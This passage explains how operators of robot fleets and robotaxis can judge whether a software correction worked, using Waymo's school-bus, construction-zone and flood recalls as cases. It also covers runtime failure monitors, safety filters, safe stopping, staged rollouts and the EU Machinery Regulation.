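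To judge a correction, the operator also has to know how often the old version failed. A period with no observed failures is good evidence of improvement only if the old version would have averaged about three observed failures in that time. In the earlier example of 1,000 robots with one failure every ten days, the operator needs 30 days without a failure, or 90 if staff notice only a third of failures. Even that shows only that the failure is rarer than before.

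### Why mileage is a poor measure

In these formulas, n is the number of encounters with the situation that used to cause failures, but robotaxi companies usually publish miles driven. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week.

If a fleet drives two million miles a week and its cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, they have 200 encounters a week and reach 3,000 in 15 weeks. At one encounter every 100,000 miles, reaching 3,000 takes almost three years. During the summer holidays, the cars keep driving but meet hardly any school buses.

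In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the more useful number, which is how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus.

Even a count of encounters can be misleading if the encounters are too similar. Suppose 3,000 clean encounters happen at the same 30 bus stops, and the layout of the stop determines whether a car fails. The operator has then tested only 30 cases, and up to 10% of all stops could still cause a failure. Strictly, the count also restarts with each software release, since a new version may behave differently.

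An operator can collect encounters faster by staging them on a closed road. At five minutes each, 3,000 staged bus stops take 250 hours. Engineers can also test the new version in a simulator on recordings of old failures. But if it handles all 25 recorded failures, for example, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 11%, and that limit applies only to situations like those 25.

### Stopped school buses

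American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo dates the software release that caused this behaviour to August 20, 2025. The release reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars sometimes moved off because the software wrongly classified them as being in the way.

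The first event Waymo later linked to this fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report about the Atlanta event.

School districts were keeping their own counts of violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May, the latest on November 11. The Austin district had documented 19 by November 24, when Topka, an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. In one Austin case, a student was still in the road when the car passed, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software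 after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in school bus incidents. Between November 5 and November 17, the company installed a correction in stages so that its cars would no longer prioritize keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

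Axios also reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These incidents are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars still had the old software until November 17. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district spokesperson who said that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of December 1. The spokesperson dated the citation but not the violation, so some accounts may be wrong to place the violation after the update.

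When Waymo filed the recall on December 10, every affected car already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin alone had counted 20 violations. Some of the Austin violations may have had another cause, or Waymo may not yet have linked all of them to the fault. Atlanta's count also begins in May, and the August software cannot have caused any violation before its release.

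The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports clear evidence of a later violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it is still investigating this and similar incidents.

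On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of the remedy. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

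The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which were the cars that could drive without a person and had the affected software in 2025. The query covers 2,895. Waymo may have retired 172 of the recalled cars since, but neither the recall report nor the coverage of the query explains the difference. Waymo has also added other cars, so the smaller number does not mean that the whole fleet shrank.

### What the school-bus counts can show

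If most incidents came after the remedy, it did not end them, but it may still have made them much rarer, because the later period is longer. The August software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If, for example, there were 12 incidents in the first period and 18 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60% even though most incidents came after the remedy.

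Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential. The public table lists only eight citations from Austin.

Austin counted 20 citations in roughly 15 weeks, or 1.3 a week. According to Waymo's statement, there were none between the end of March and early November 2026, a period with about 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, that puts the 95% upper limit at 0.15 citations a week, about a ninth of the earlier rate in Austin alone. If the statement is complete and districts kept watching as closely, something clearly improved.

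It is less clear that the November 2025 update caused the improvement. The January violation came after that update, and a later change could equally explain the clean record since March. Citations also undercount violations, since someone has to record the car and then issue the ticket. The September 22 event that Waymo later identified as the first did not lead to a citation.

### Freeway construction zones

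In the second case, on April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make the cars more aware of closures. Those measures were evidently not enough, because on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

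These 13 entries led to a recall of 3,871 cars in June. Waymo's first report to NHTSA, dated June 17, lists software improvements as the planned remedy. Its amended report, dated July 2, confirms that Waymo installed them. Waymo began updating cars on June 16, began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and finished the updates on June 29.

The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone.

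Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the documents for the next recall list eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. A car had also tried to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Waymo soon stopped freeway driving nationwide.

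Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One covers driving in closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other covers intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic. The Straits Times reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that fault on November 6.

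The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. An early report listed in the Machine Record, a registry of incidents, gave the count as 3,871. That is the number from the June recall, so the report probably repeated it by mistake.

An operator who checked the June update too early might have concluded that it worked, because the dated incidents in Rivers's account begin more than three months after freeway driving resumed. Such incidents also tend to cluster, since a layout of cones that misleads one car may mislead the next. The 13 entries in spring fell on only three days, so they were closer to three independent events than to 13. To apply the rule of three, an operator should count different closures rather than the cars that passed them.

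### Restricting the cars and correcting the software

The number of failures in a week is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of failing in each one. A correction reduces the chance of failing, while an operator can reduce the number of encounters by restricting the operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a robot is allowed to work.

Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads shows the difference between the two. The car mentioned earlier, which continued into flood water, was empty and on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. This happened in San Antonio on April 20, during extreme weather (Geo News, *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue*, 2026). The same day, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads that might flood.

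Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers 3,791 cars and calls this restriction an interim remedy. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the final remedy as not supplied and requires Waymo to file an amended report. All the cars had the restriction by then, but one that still reached deep water could have made the same choice as before.

Suppose the cars meet 200 flooded lanes a month and drive into 1% of them. A restriction that cuts the encounters to four a month reduces the expected failures from two a month to about one every two years. But if the operator lifts the restriction because the record has been clean, the cars will go back to two failures a month.

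A restriction also makes a later correction harder to check because it reduces the number of encounters. At four a month, 3,000 encounters without a failure would take more than 60 years. The operator has to test the correction in a simulator or on a closed course, or lift the restriction gradually and watch closely.

The recalls since December 2025 differ in what Waymo had done by the time it filed:

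| Recall | Cars | Fault | Restriction or correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software installed before filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into water on faster roads | Restriction, with final remedy in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Restriction, then software installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Restriction, with remedy in development |
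| November 2026 | 4,488 | Misjudging manual traffic control | Software installed before filing |

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June recall as the sixth, so the two in November bring the total to eight. Three of the eight came before December 2025: one about predicting how a towed vehicle would move, one about detecting poles, and one from May 2025.

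Recall counts are a poor measure of how safe the cars are. A company that files a recall for every software fault it finds will have more recalls than one that corrects the same faults without filing one. Waymo filed the school-bus and manual-traffic recalls after it had installed the updates.

### Why the failures came back

One explanation is that each remedy was incomplete. The school-bus update dealt with cars that moved off because their software classified them as in the way. If cars also passed buses for other reasons, the update would not have fixed those cases. The gap between Waymo's 12 linked citations and Austin's 20 offers some support for this explanation, as does Atlanta's count from May.

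Another possibility is that a new variant of the failure appeared. In the January violation, the car asked a person for help and received a wrong answer. This mechanism differs from the one in the recall report, though the danger to the child at the bus stop is the same. A correction can make such a variant more common, since a more cautious car may ask for help more often. Nobody has established that this happened in Austin.

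A larger fleet could also produce more incidents, even if each car fails less often, because it encounters more buses and road works. The November 2026 recall covered 46% more cars than the December 2025 recall.

This is hard to allow for in the freeway record. The spring entries span 38 days and the autumn entries span 40. The November recalls cover 16% more cars than the June one, so at the spring rate per car there would have been about 16 entries in autumn. There were 11, which suggests a small improvement at best.

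But if there were no entries between June 25 and September 30, the later period is 137 days. The spring rate would have produced about 54 entries in that time, so 11 entries would be a reduction of about 80%. Both calculations are rough because the entries came in clusters, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of freeway miles is not public.

Finally, people may have become better at reporting failures. The Austin bus in the NTSB's account had cameras to record vehicles that passed its stop arms. After the first videos from Atlanta, school staff and journalists had reason to check for Waymo cars. Suppose the cars commit four violations a week and people report a quarter of them. If an update halves the violations while publicity raises the share reported to three quarters, reports rise from 1 to 1.5 a week.

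Exposure and reporting can distort the counts, but neither can cause a violation if the failure is gone. The January violation must therefore have come from an incomplete remedy or a new variant of the failure, and the NTSB's account suggests a new variant. For the freeway incidents, an incomplete remedy is more plausible, because the autumn entries into active construction zones match the defect described in the June recall, and Waymo had finished installing the software. However, some of the autumn cars may have had the sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover.

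To decide between these explanations, investigators need the software version in each incident, the reason the car moved, and any exchange with a remote worker. NHTSA asked for all three in its December 2025 information request. An outside observer with only a list of citations can't tell the explanations apart.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has a good overall crash record despite the recurring failures. In late 2025, it said its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians. By September 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

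These claims have some independent support. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* agree that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* dates an Ars Technica review to March 2025, before the August software and the freeway entries, so that review cannot help to judge either correction.

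Even a current crash record would give little information about a single rare failure. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* cites a reported total of 170 million autonomous miles by mid-2026. If human drivers would have had 34 serious crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had three, Waymo's total would be 91% lower. One more serious crash, at a stopped school bus, would reduce that figure only to 88%.

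## Limiting harm before a failure is corrected

An operator may need months to correct a failure and confirm that the correction works, and the flawed policy keeps running on every arm in the meantime. The operator can limit the harm by restricting the operating domain, as Waymo did on freeways and flood-prone roads. The supermarket operator could have shop staff place all tall jars by hand. Such restrictions only work if the operator knows which situations cause the failure, but other measures can limit the harm from failures that nobody has identified yet.

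### Watching for known failures and unfamiliar conditions

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a robot as it works and signals likely failure or unfamiliar conditions. A failure predictor learns from past failures, so it can recognise an arm about to catch the rim of a jar, but it may miss a new kind of failure. A detector of unfamiliar conditions learns from normal operation, so it can flag a strange object without any record of failures. However, it may also flag a harmless new cereal box and miss an arm that fails in an ordinary scene.

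Earlier systems had combined the two for single tasks. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced Sirius-Fleet, which extended the idea to a fleet that does many tasks.

1. A network trained on varied robot recordings compresses recent camera images into short lists of numbers and predicts several ways the next moments could unfold.
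2. A failure predictor scores these possible futures. It learns from human interventions, treating the moments just before a person took over as failures.
3. A second program measures how far the predicted futures are from the nearest cluster of past situations. If the average distance is above a limit, the situation counts as unfamiliar. The limit is looser for tasks that need little human help.
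4. If either program signals trouble, the system calls a person, who watches the robot and can take control. Engineers later retrain the policy and both programs on the new data.

Across 12 simulated tasks and ten real ones, the robots and their human helpers together succeeded more than 95% of the time. Because that figure includes the human help, it does not measure how well the policy worked alone. In the first round, people had to watch every robot because there were no interventions for the predictor to learn from. The predictor also cannot learn about failures that people overlooked. Liu and colleagues say the system suits slow tasks in which a remote operator can easily correct mistakes, which excludes tasks such as catching a falling jar.

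*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor that can start without recorded failures. It matches the images from the job so far with those from each human demonstration and measures the mismatch with the closest one. It raises an alarm if that mismatch is larger than in nearly all successful jobs.

They report an average accuracy of nearly 95% on four real tasks. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed jobs that set off an alarm and the share of successful jobs that did not. In a more detailed comparison, accuracy was 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the four would average 93.7%, so the 95% figure probably comes from different tests. On the mug task, the monitor missed 22% of failed jobs and raised false alarms in 18% of successful ones.

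One false alarm occurred because the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug, although it eventually succeeded. In another job, the warning came well after the mistake. The monitor reacts only once a job has departed from the demonstrations, which may be too late. For example, a jar that slides off a shelf 1.2 metres high hits the floor in half a second.

Researchers have often given a monitor credit for raising an alarm at any point during a failed job, even if the warning came late. In *FailureSpot* (2026), the developers instead score their monitor at every moment. Existing datasets did not record when failures began, so the developers went through the recordings frame by frame and marked where the robot first clearly went wrong.

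### Missed failures and false alarms

Most monitors give each moment a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

Suppose the 500 supermarket arms each do 200 jobs a day, and 1% of these 100,000 jobs would end in a breakage. Each alarm takes a person one minute to check. The table shows three thresholds for the same imaginary monitor.

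| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 9,900 | 181 hours |
| Middle | 730 | 270 | 990 | 29 hours |
| High | 440 | 560 | 99 | 9 hours |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a failure could do. If the arms only break jars, catching 220 more failures than the middle threshold does is probably not worth 181 hours of staff time, but it may be if the arms could injure someone.

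At the low threshold, 91% of alarms are false, even though the monitor raises no alarm on 90% of successful jobs, because successful jobs are so much more common than failures. The share of false alarms grows as the policy improves. If only 0.1% of jobs would fail, the same threshold gives 95 real alarms a day and 9,990 false ones. Staff who find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 may stop checking carefully.

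### Why a calibrated threshold can fail

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the rate of false alarms. Suppose engineers record the highest score from each of 99 successful jobs and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of these. If the next successful job comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. Robot monitors often use a version in which the threshold changes during the job, because some steps normally score higher than others.

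The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also depends on new jobs resembling the old ones, and distribution shift undermines that assumption. Suppose the scores of successful jobs are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. A threshold of 26.4 then gives false alarms in 10% of those jobs. If dimmer lights add 5 to every score, the false alarm rate rises to about 39%. A change that lowers the scores would instead hide real failures.

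In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make calibration hold up better in changed conditions. They took SAFE, an existing monitor that predicts failure from a VLA's internal activity, and added jobs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to both its training data and the data that set its threshold.

This improved detection, but results on a real arm were still poor for one of the two VLAs tested. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. With the VLA π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and the best improved version scored 0.58, but declaring every job a failure would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the full method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always declaring failure.

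This comparison looks worse for the monitors because about 58% of the π0 test jobs failed, which makes "always failure" a good guess, and because each monitor's score is averaged over nine thresholds, including bad ones. A well-chosen threshold might do much better, but an operator has to choose it before knowing what the new conditions will be like.

Adding altered scenes has the same weakness for monitors as for policies, because engineers can include only changes they have thought of. If all the arms run the same monitor, they also share its blind spots.

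### Safety filters

A safety filter changes a command just before the motors carry it out if the command would break a safety limit. Unlike a monitor, it does not have to predict whether the job will succeed.

One common design uses a control barrier function, h. This is a formula that gives a positive number when the robot is inside its safe set, zero at the edge and a negative number outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

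dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. Of the allowed commands, it picks the one closest to the policy's. The robot may approach the edge quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer.

For example, suppose the arm must stay at least 30 centimetres from a shopper's hand. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.3 metres, and let α be 2 per second. At a distance of 50 centimetres, h is 0.2 metres, so the arm may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.6, the filter reduces it to 0.4 and does not change any sideways movement. At 35 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. If the shopper reaches towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second from 50 centimetres away, the arm must back away at 0.1 metres per second.

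If the robot starts in the safe set and the condition always holds, it stays in that set whatever the policy commands. A good filter can therefore protect people from a policy that nobody has corrected yet.

As with the safety layers used during learning, the guarantee depends on correct sensing and a correct model of how the robot moves. If the camera overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the filter lets the arm come within 20 centimetres of the shopper. Delayed measurements can also let the arm get too close. If the arm starts from rest at 50 centimetres, the policy keeps pushing it towards the shopper's hand, and the filter's measurements are 0.4 seconds old, the arm gets as close as 24 centimetres. A heavy bottle can have a similar effect by making the arm brake more slowly than the model predicts.

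Some limits are also hard to put into a formula. To stop the arm from knocking over jars, the filter would need to know where every jar is and how much force would tip it. Two limits can conflict, for instance if shoppers reach in from both sides and every movement brings the arm closer to one of them. A filter that keeps changing the policy's commands may also take the arm into positions missing from the policy's training data, so the arm may stay safe but never finish the job.

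### When stopping is safe

When a monitor raises an alarm or a filter finds no safe movement, the usual response is to stop the robot. This is generally safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but a suction gripper drops the jar it is holding if the pump loses power, and an arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a shelf keeps the hand trapped.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to halt the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It also requires that a machine not drop what it is holding. After a normal stop, the machine cuts power to its motors. A machine that needs power to stay safely in position can instead use an operational stop, which keeps the power on while the control system checks that the machine stays still.

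A standing humanoid needs its motors to balance. If a humanoid 1.6 metres tall loses power while leaning two degrees and topples like a rigid pole, it hits the ground in about 1.5 seconds, with its head moving at roughly 7 metres per second. The robot would be safer if it crouched or sat down before the power was cut, but that requires working sensors and a working balance controller, and either may be the part that failed.

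A humanoid can fall over when it stops suddenly, and a car that stops in traffic can be hit by other vehicles. If the car brakes hard from 72 kilometres an hour, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. The car is still an obstacle after it stops, like the Baidu robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane of Wuhan's ring road. Pulling over is better, but the car has to keep driving to do it. Designers of humanoids and cars therefore need a backup controller that can move the machine to a safe position when the main policy has failed, ideally with its own sensors and power.

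### Sharing a few human helpers

A stopped robot often needs a person to get it working again. With N robots and M people, where N is much larger, someone has to decide who helps which robot. Robohub's account of interactive fleet learning treats this as a mathematical problem. An allocation rule takes the current states of all the robots and their shared policy and produces a table of zeros and ones, in which a one means that a particular person should help a particular robot. The aim is to maximise the return on human effort, mentioned earlier, which in full is

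(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human actions)

averaged over many runs. A rule scores badly if it leaves robots stuck, but also if it sends people to robots that would have managed by themselves.

In the Berkeley group's method, each robot calculates its own priority score. The group compared five allocation rules in simulations with 100 robots and ten programs standing in for people. It also ran a physical test in which four robot arms pushed blocks and two people controlled them from another building. The trends were roughly the same as in the simulations.

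ARMADA assigns the earliest request in the queue to the next free person, which works well if requests are spread out. Suppose 20 supermarket arms ask for help at once, three people are available, and each request takes two minutes. The last arms then wait 12 minutes, and the average wait is nearly six. A request about a jar slipping from a gripper may be near the end of the queue. A priority rule would move that request to the front, but it would not reduce the average wait if all requests take equally long. The power outage in San Francisco showed how a shared cause can overwhelm remote staff with simultaneous requests, so robots need to be able to wait safely.

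A low threshold also causes false alarms, which take up the same helpers' time. Priority scores can be wrong too, because an arm's monitor may not detect its mistake. Helpers also make mistakes, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

Some problems need a person on site. If an arm in the ARMADA trials tipped over a cup of marbles, a remote operator could not put the marbles back, so the arm retraced its movements to an earlier position while a person restored the scene, then continued the job from there. Over three rounds of work and retraining, the average success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points and the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 points. The gain in success was more than four times that of an earlier system that required people to watch full-time. However, ARMADA needed more human intervention than the earlier system in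 the first round, and Yu and colleagues call relying on people to reset scenes a temporary solution.

### Releasing a new version in stages

An operator can also limit the harm from a new policy by releasing it gradually.

In **shadow running**, the old policy controls the arm while the new one receives the same images and computes actions that the arm does not carry out. By comparing the two, engineers can find software crashes, slow responses and obviously wrong commands without risk to shoppers. But they see the new policy only in situations that the old one created. If the new policy would nudge a jar and then react badly when it leans, engineers may see the nudge but not the bad reaction.

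**Deploying to a small group first** tests the new policy's own actions on only a few arms. If the policy breaks something in 1% of jobs, it would cause 20 breakages a day on ten arms, compared with 1,000 across the full fleet.

Such a test can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the new version drops something dangerous once in 50,000 jobs. Ten arms do 14,000 jobs in a week, so they have only a 24% chance of revealing the failure. After the full release, it would happen twice a day on average. The ten arms would have to work for 75 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it before the full release. Adding a second week with 50 arms raises the chance from 24% to about 81%.

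If ten of the 500 shops stock a jar that causes trouble, ten shops picked at random have an 82% chance of including none of them. Engineers should instead choose shops with different products, cameras and lighting.

**Rollback** means reinstalling the previous version when the new one causes trouble. It is quick if the operator has kept the old parameter file and its matching settings and camera software. Each arm should finish or safely abandon its current job before it switches. Rollback also restores the old version's faults. If the old policy broke tall jars and the new one handles them correctly but crushes cartons, the operator has to choose which fault to accept until engineers have a version with neither.

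### Robot standards and the Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was extensively revised in 2025. It concentrates on protective measures such as guards, stopping functions and limits on speed and contact force. An engineer can check most of these without predicting what a learned policy will do. But the standard covers industrial workplaces, not shops open to customers. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was also drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively.

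The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers robot arms in warehouses and supermarkets but not motor vehicles under the EU's separate vehicle rules, so it has little bearing on robotaxis.

Its strictest procedures apply to machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function. An outside body has to take part in assessing these systems, whereas manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves. A learned program that stops the arm when it detects a hand performs a safety function, but a policy that only places jars normally would not, even though it can cause accidents. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that changes only when engineers release a new version.

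Machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy have to meet further requirements:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the way the behaviour is intended to evolve.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
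- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

For machines in general, a log of which safety software versions were uploaded, and when, must remain available for five years after each upload.

The main legal question after an update is whether the update is a "substantial modification". It is one only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine now needs extra protection. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine reassessed or, where the rules allow, reassess it themselves.

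A supermarket operator that retrains the policy of a robot arm it bought could therefore become the arm's legal manufacturer, but only if all these conditions hold. A planned monthly update from the original manufacturer is not a substantial modification, even if it replaces the whole policy. The manufacturer must still ensure its machines keep meeting the safety requirements. If it has reason to believe they no longer comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

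In July 2026, an amendment moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. The European Commission must add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but manufacturers may use those adopted under the AI Act in the meantime.

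The Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the regulation will also apply, expects the new requirements to include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents (*Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact*, 2026). These duties could make repeated failures in a fleet easier to detect. But they will cover only AI that affects safety, in types of machine that the regulation already lists for stricter assessment. The British government expects few current machines to qualify. The manufacturer will therefore probably still decide for itself how much to test each new version of a policy that only places jars.
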